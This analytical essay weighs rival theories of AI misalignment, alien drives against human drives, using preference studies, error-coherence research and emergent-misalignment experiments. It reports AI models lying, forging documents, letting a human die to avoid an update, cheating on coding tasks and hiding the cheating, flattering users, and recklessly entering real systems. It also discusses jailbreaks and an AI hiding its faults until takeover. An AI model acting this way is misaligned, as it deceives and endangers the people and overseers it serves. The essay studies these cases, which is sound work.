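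Whether Yudkowsky needed new predictions therefore depends on which claim he was defending. The claim that people want some things more than others, and act on what they expect, leaves almost no room for adjustment and hardly needs a new test. The claim that AI trained on hard problems will pursue results dangerously needs further assumptions about how strongly training instils this pattern and what the AI comes to want. Those assumptions leave plenty of room for adjustment, and Yudkowsky's examples from everyday human behaviour don't test them.

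### Worth believing and worth working on

Fruitfulness can be a reason to believe a theory or a reason to work on it. A theory that has already revealed new phenomena has some evidence in its favour, while one that merely suggests good experiments may deserve researchers' time even if it is probably false. Kepler, for example, had reason to work on Copernicus's system before it predicted any better than Ptolemy's.

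*Threat Model Literature Review*, a 2022 survey of AI-risk models, judges them by the second kind of fruitfulness, which is how much each model helps people choose research projects. It warns readers not to take the results as an overall verdict. It criticizes Carlsmith's report for not explaining how people would come to build the dangerous systems, which makes it hard to think of concrete research questions. It praises a model of Ngo's for describing a specific deep-learning system, which experimenters can work on more easily, but notes that the specifics could become outdated.

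Detail makes a model more useful for guiding research but worse as a forecast, because each added claim is another that could be wrong. People can therefore reasonably spend their time on a detailed model while thinking that a vaguer one is more likely to be right.

### Simple theories and simple minds

"Simple" is also ambiguous, because it can describe a theory or the thing the theory is about. Yudkowsky meant the second when he called the coherence in the brain simple. A short theory can also describe something complicated, as "a trained network ends up with thousands of unrelated urges" does.

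A model by the researcher Rohin Shah, which appears in *Threat Model Literature Review*, makes the difference clear. Its central example of a consequentialist program does the following:

1. List all possible plans.
2. Predict the consequences of each plan with a world model, W.
3. Score those consequences with a metric, M.
4. Carry out the plan with the highest score.

The procedure is very short, but W has to contain everything the AI knows about the world, and M could be as complicated as human morality. A mind can therefore plan simply and still have complicated goals. No real network could run this program, because listing every plan would take far too much computation. Shah claims that training finds a program that approximates its results, and the review calls the form of that approximation a key uncertainty.

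People sometimes argue that training favours simple functions, so a network will learn the simplest goal that fits its training. This is a claim about networks that experiments can test. A general preference for simple theories doesn't support it, even if simplicity is a sign of truth. Also, a goal that is simple for a network to represent might not look simple to a person.

### Testing the prediction on preferences

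Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested something close to Yudkowsky's prediction on 23 large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that this formula matched the model's choices as closely as possible:

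P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the difference between two utilities into a probability. If the formula fits well, a single scale of value describes the model's choices.

The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a circle, as with the apples, pears and plums, was below 1%, compared with 25% if each choice were made by coin flip. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the probability-weighted average of the values they gave the prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

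These results fit the parts of Yudkowsky's prediction about values and probabilities, made more than three years earlier. Critics doubt that the preferences are as firm as they look. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reported that high-level findings of the study did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models with "equal preference" and "depends" as allowed answers. When asked directly for their preferences, models gave such answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Consistent indifference is compatible with a utility function, but "depends" gives no ranking. Mazeika and colleagues did find stable preferences across seven languages and several wordings, but those checks still forced the models to choose.

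Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for inconsistency in another way. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4 were:

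| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but consistency did not rise steadily with size, since the largest model did worse than the middle one. The test is strict because one small dip anywhere on a ladder means failure. If the six steps were independent, a pass rate of 74.3% would mean about 95% of steps went the right way. The low scores are thus compatible with a roughly consistent ranking, though 25.3% would still mean about one step in five went wrong.

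The last part of Yudkowsky's prediction, that these weights guide the use of limited resources, has held up less well. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that a single ranking predicted seven models' choices, with 94.4% accuracy on choices not used to fit it. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Blinded AI judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better work 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve.

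This shows that a clear ranking on a questionnaire is weak evidence about what a model will work for. It doesn't show that the models have no preferences, because a conscientious translator also works equally hard for clients they like and dislike.

Even the successful parts of the prediction don't favour Yudkowsky's theory by much, because the theory that language models imitate humans also predicts them. The models learn from human writing, and humans have fairly consistent preferences. Suppose the results had a probability of 0.9 under consequentialism and 0.8 under imitation. Someone who started at even odds should then move only to about 53% for consequentialism, even if the prediction was new.

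### Inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied coherence in mistakes instead of preferences. They asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and close to 1 if its mistakes are scattered. The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family.

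Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so it was not only because harder questions take longer. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

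RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this technical "incoherence" is not what people ordinarily mean by the word, and that the results don't justify conclusions about future alignment. To illustrate the first objection, suppose a model answers two-option questions and errs at random 2% of the time. Its error-incoherence is about 98% under squared error, while a model that is always wrong in the same way scores 0. The measure describes the make-up of the errors, not their number, so a very reliable agent can score as highly incoherent. Nor does a low score show that a model is pursuing a goal, since it may just consistently choose the wrong answer to a chemistry question.

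Hägele and colleagues also argue that people should expect AI to act as an optimiser only after considerable effort, because almost none of the possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal. But systems that translate French are also very rare, and training finds them. How coherent models remain over long tasks is better evidence, and it has changed a lot since the researchers did this work in 2025. In March 2025 the best public models succeeded about half of the time on software tasks that take skilled people about an hour, and the best models can now complete much longer tasks. This is hard to reconcile with models becoming incoherent as tasks get longer, although a model can finish an assigned task without having stable goals of its own.

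The study's tasks had well-specified objectives, so its prediction of scattered errors may not hold where developers train a model on the wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues worry that consistent errors would then come to dominate as the model becomes more capable.

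## Rival explanations of AI misbehaviour and the charge of unfalsifiability

Measuring how consistent an AI's errors are doesn't show what drives it. Since 2025 people have argued mainly over three theories about that.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the "alien drives" explanation in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think training gives an AI a tangle of strange drives that produce helpful behaviour in ordinary conditions but would produce different behaviour in unusual ones, or once the AI had more power. They compare this to how evolution "trained" humans to pass on their genes, which worked until people invented birth control.

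Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, answered in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that "human drives" explain AI misbehaviour better, because AI misbehaves in recognisably human ways. An AI could get such drives from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from vast amounts of human writing. Barnett and colleagues add that the rest of training is much more like the way a brain learns than like evolution. Evolution can only adjust genes, while training adjusts every connection in the network directly.

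Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the third theory, that "it's easy to make AIs nice", to the AI companies. It's hard to find anyone at these companies who puts it that strongly. Jan Leike, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (making AI do what its developers intend), told Transformer (*No, alignment isn’t solved*) that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. But he also said researchers are still working "on easy mode", because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going really badly at 25%.

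### Six kinds of case

In an online supplement to the book, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of case that they think look just like alien drives:

1. An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, hid its abilities, forged legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware. Anthropic said the released version was roughly in line with other models.
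2. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic wrote, nine out of ten AI models were willing to let a human die, or at least acted as if they were, to avoid an update.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard coding tasks. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
4. xAI's Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
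5. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
6. Chatbots encouraged some users in delusions, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues claim that human drives can explain all six examples of misbehaviour. For one example, they point out that Hitler was a real person and wildly antisemitic. They don't go through the other five, but that is easy to do, since people also blackmail, cheat, flatter and fight for their lives.

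The sixth example supports their view most strongly. ChatGPT can explain why nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, but it encourages them anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as early evidence that an AI can know what friendliness requires without acting on it. But many humans also know what friendliness requires and don't act on it.

The cases do count against the idea that niceness is easy. Suppose their probability was 0.8 if the alien-drives theory is true, 0.8 if the human-drives theory is true, and 0.1 if niceness is easy. Someone who began by giving each theory a probability of one-third should then give about 6% to easy niceness and 47% to each of the others. Yudkowsky and Soares compared their theory of alien drives with easy niceness, the rival it could most easily beat, and that comparison gives no reason to prefer alien drives to human drives.

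A second list in the supplement would have served them better, and Barnett and colleagues don't discuss most of it. Two AI models left to talk to each other can drift into strange gibberish. GPT-5 has written awful prose that other language models rate as delightful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing Minecraft, kept walling players into a small box to "protect" them. Few humans do anything like this. Some items on the list are weaker, though. A chatbot that describes a holiday with its ex-wife is behaving as expected for a system that learned to imitate people.

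Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of a friendly AI, because developers trained the AI until it talked that way, and an AI that plays a sea captain doesn't become one. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody trained the coworker to hand out cookies until it looked sincere. But the sea captain argument also undercuts Yudkowsky and Soares's own evidence. If playing a nice character reveals little about what drives an AI, then so does playing a Nazi, which removes most of case 4's value as evidence.

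The three theories compare like this on the virtues:

| Theory | Simplicity | Scope | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien drives | One assumption about training, but very complicated minds | Any AI from methods like today's, including superintelligence | AI that stays well behaved under strange conditions |
| Human drives | One assumption about where drives come from, plus another about which humans the AI resembles | Today's chatbots, and later AI if it still learns mostly from people | Behaviour that no human would show |
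| Easy to make nice | Fewest assumptions | Today's AI, and later AI if it stays easy | Serious misbehaviour that survives efforts to remove it |

The easy niceness theory rules out the most behaviour and has done worst. Defenders of the human drives theory don't mention that it fits almost any intelligible behaviour, since humans range from saints to Hitler. To be worth much as an explanation, it has to predict which kinds of behaviour will be common. Barnett and colleagues partly do this by noting that bad behaviour is rare in AIs, as it is among people.

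Critics also argue that superintelligent AI would be acceptable if it were morally similar to humans, and that Yudkowsky and Soares should agree because they favour making humans more intelligent. This argument is too quick, because a small share of humans would do terrible things with enough power. The AI in charge could have human drives and resemble those people.

### Emergent misalignment

A better test is a finding made after these theories were formed. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported what they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each, a user asked for ordinary code and the answer included a security flaw without mentioning it.

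According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press notice for the version published in *Nature*, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. It also sometimes listed leading Nazis, and explained the appeal of each, when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner.

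The team varied the training to find the cause, and Evans described the results in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. The effect disappeared when the team removed the security holes, and mostly disappeared when the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have responded to the deception rather than to the bad code itself.

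The team had not been looking for this. They had trained the model for an earlier project on whether AI can describe its own habits, and noticed that it rated itself as poorly aligned. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible findings with the real ones mixed in. The blogger Zvi recounts in *On Emergent Misalignment* that those researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler. After publication, many people said the results were obvious. One commenter, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted them and was still surprised, but he had predicted only that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways.

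Yudkowsky wrote that he "wouldn't have called this outcome" and that it was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. He took it to suggest that an AI's good qualities become linked, so developers might push AI further before it becomes dangerous. On another page of the supplement, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, he and Soares call it a minor positive update. They doubt that the AI's learned concept of "goodness" matches real goodness, and they say that having a concept of goodness isn't the same as being driven by it.

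Both points may be right, but they explain the result only after the fact. If a model's drives were alien and unrelated to each other, there would be no particular reason to expect a habit of writing bad code to come with every other kind of stereotypical villainy.

The human drives account explains the malicious behaviour better. Evans suggests that a chatbot is playing a character, the assistant, and that training on insecure code changes the character. Human writing contains few people who are malicious when writing Python but good in everything else, so a generally nasty character is a more probable fit for the insecure code. Evans doesn't consider this a full explanation, because neural networks can also learn very narrow habits.

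A competing explanation was that the retrained model simply reverses the rules its developers had taught it. But *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) reports that the effect also appears in models that haven't yet been trained on human preferences, which would have fewer such rules to reverse. The idea of a character has been fruitful as well as convenient. OpenAI researchers later found internal features associated with bad characters, and some retrained models wrote in their reasoning that they should adopt a "bad boy persona".

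Nothing here shows that Barnett and colleagues foresaw the result, and Evans knows of no theory that did. The result also weakens their claim that people get what they train for. Their example is a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest and comes to condemn it too. In this experiment, researchers could read every line of the training data and still did not expect the model's answers about Nazis. That supports Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier claim that the motives training produces would be practically impossible to predict.

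### The incidents of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected.

Anthropic found two faults in the models. Their reasoning was biased, in that they tended to interpret evidence about whether their surroundings were real in whatever way justified carrying on. They were also reckless, willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between AI agents and no attempt to hide anything. It judged the two faults to be severe cases of known problems, not a new kind of misalignment. Anthropic is assessing its own products, though it has also agreed to an independent investigation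 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI.

Easy niceness again fit the evidence poorly. A company that works hard on alignment ran its usual tests before release, and they showed no sign of misalignment this severe.

Yudkowsky and Soares had written in 2025 that people should look at how AI behaves in strange, high-pressure environments, because these reveal the gap between what developers wanted and what they got. The incidents fit that advice well, but they fit the idea of a secret agenda less well, since the models kept to the exercise they were given. One could describe the models as having an alien drive to finish the task by any means, but such a drive is also an obvious result of rewarding AI for finishing tasks.

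Human drives can explain the same facts fairly easily. People who badly want to finish something are good at persuading themselves that what they're doing is fine, although most professional security testers would presumably have stopped to ask. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the job properly, among the most plausible future risks because it already happens. The incidents look more like reward hacking than a plot against humanity. Both theories predicted something of this general kind but not these particular incidents, so the incidents should barely change the odds between the two.

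The assessment supported one of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments more directly. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that nobody can test the alien-drives theory until it is too late. They call a theory of deep learning "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make them friendly at their present level of ability. Each time, the two said their theory had always been compatible with the new evidence.

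The same essay also says that the six cases point towards human drives instead, and that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict that people would catch AI plotting to kill everyone. This is in some tension with the charge of unfalsifiability, because a theory is falsifiable if observations can count against it. The charge applies better to how the theory's defenders handle such observations than to the theory itself.

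One reply is that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. A spectator who can't guess a single move of a strong chess program can still be sure that it will beat an amateur. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰. This is a fair point about prediction in general, but people trust these forecasts because chess programs have won many games and physicists have observed many atoms decay. No such record exists for superintelligence. Many endpoint forecasts also come with predictions that can be checked sooner. An astronomer who says that an asteroid will hit the earth can also say where it will be in the sky next week.

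The more an endpoint forecast claims, the more support it needs. People once reasoned that machines could fly because birds do. They were right, even though the early designs with birdlike wings failed. Similar reasoning can show that superintelligence is possible and might be dangerous, but it can't show that extinction is nearly certain.

Another reply is that testability is a relation between theories. If the theory that AIs will have alien drives and the theory that they will have human ones predict the same things until superintelligence arrives, neither can be tested against the other before then. Concluding that a theory is false because nobody can test it would refute both. People should instead say that they find one theory more probable for other reasons and don't expect the evidence to change that soon. The alien drives theory has been testable against other rivals. People who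 expected powerful, general AI agents made a risky prediction against those who thought them centuries away, and did well. But that success doesn't favour the theory over the view of someone like Barnett, who also expects powerful AI.

This reply is correct, but it covers only theories that really do predict the same things. Suppose an experiment has five possible results. A permissive theory gives each a probability of 0.2, while a bolder theory gives 0.6 to the first and 0.1 to each of the others. If the first result occurs, the odds on the bolder theory triple, because 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Someone who started at even odds should now be at 75%, and someone who started at 20% should be at about 43%. If any other result occurs, the odds on the bolder theory halve. The permissive theory therefore becomes less probable whenever its rival gave a higher probability to what happened, even if nothing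 contradicts it. Pointing out that it was compatible with the result is a poor defence.

Yudkowsky and Soares could take such risks. They say that no amount of effort by AI companies has stopped "jailbreaking", in which people write odd prompts that make an AI ignore its rules, and that the weirdness keeps leaking out. Their theory would seem to imply that this will continue. If several generations of AI came and went without a successful jailbreak, that should count against them. (Barnett and colleagues consider jailbreaks irrelevant, because they see no reason to expect that superintelligent AI will face inputs chosen to trip it up.)

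But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that lessons from today's AI might not carry over to superintelligence, which may come from quite different methods. If this means that good behaviour by today's chatbots would hardly lower the probability of catastrophe, then bad behaviour can hardly raise it, and the six cases matter much less to their argument than the supplement suggests.

### Trial and correction

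Kuhn's list includes consistency with other accepted theories, and Barnett and colleagues seem to have the advantage on this criterion. People made cars, planes and electricity safe by building them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. Barnett and colleagues say the same has happened with AI, since OpenAI got GPT-5 to follow instructions far better than GPT-1 did by patching one problem after another.

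Yudkowsky and Soares say superintelligence is different because whatever keeps it safe has to work the first time. They argue that AI will at some point go from being too weak to kill everyone or resist correction to being able to do both. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp change. They expect a long middle stage in which AI, like Microsoft, is neither easy to shut down nor able to take over the world, and people can notice problems and correct them.

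Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that gradual progress doesn't remove the difficulty. The Viking 1 lander could receive new software on Mars, but in 1982 a battery update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and nobody could contact it again to undo the mistake. NASA had experience from earlier probes when it built the Mars Observer, but lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, using lessons from the First World War. It expected an army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest. The Germans came through too fast for the French to respond, and France fell.

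Yudkowsky grants that learning beforehand helps but argues that it may not be enough. Both sides therefore accept that experiments are useful, but they disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker AI will still hold for stronger AI. As with Soares's conditions for survival, a lot depends on whether safety needs all those lessons to hold or only one of several safeguards to work, and examples from space travel can't settle that.

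Consistency with accepted knowledge doesn't clearly favour trial and correction either. The method has worked where failures were visible and someone was left to learn from them. But some projects don't allow repairs, and plenty of those succeed anyway. Germany, for example, had only one try at the Ardennes. A long middle stage helps only if AI in that stage shows the faults that would matter later. An AI that would turn on people only once it was sure to win might show none of them.

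There is some reassurance for now. Evans says that misaligned models often, though not always, write their bad intentions into reasoning that people can read. People also survived the incidents of 2026 and learned from them. In a simulated test that Anthropic built afterwards, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This is how trial and correction should work, although Anthropic is unsure how well the test reflects real situations. But Anthropic added the test to its checks only after the incidents, and Yudkowsky's argument is about a failure that nobody would survive to correct.
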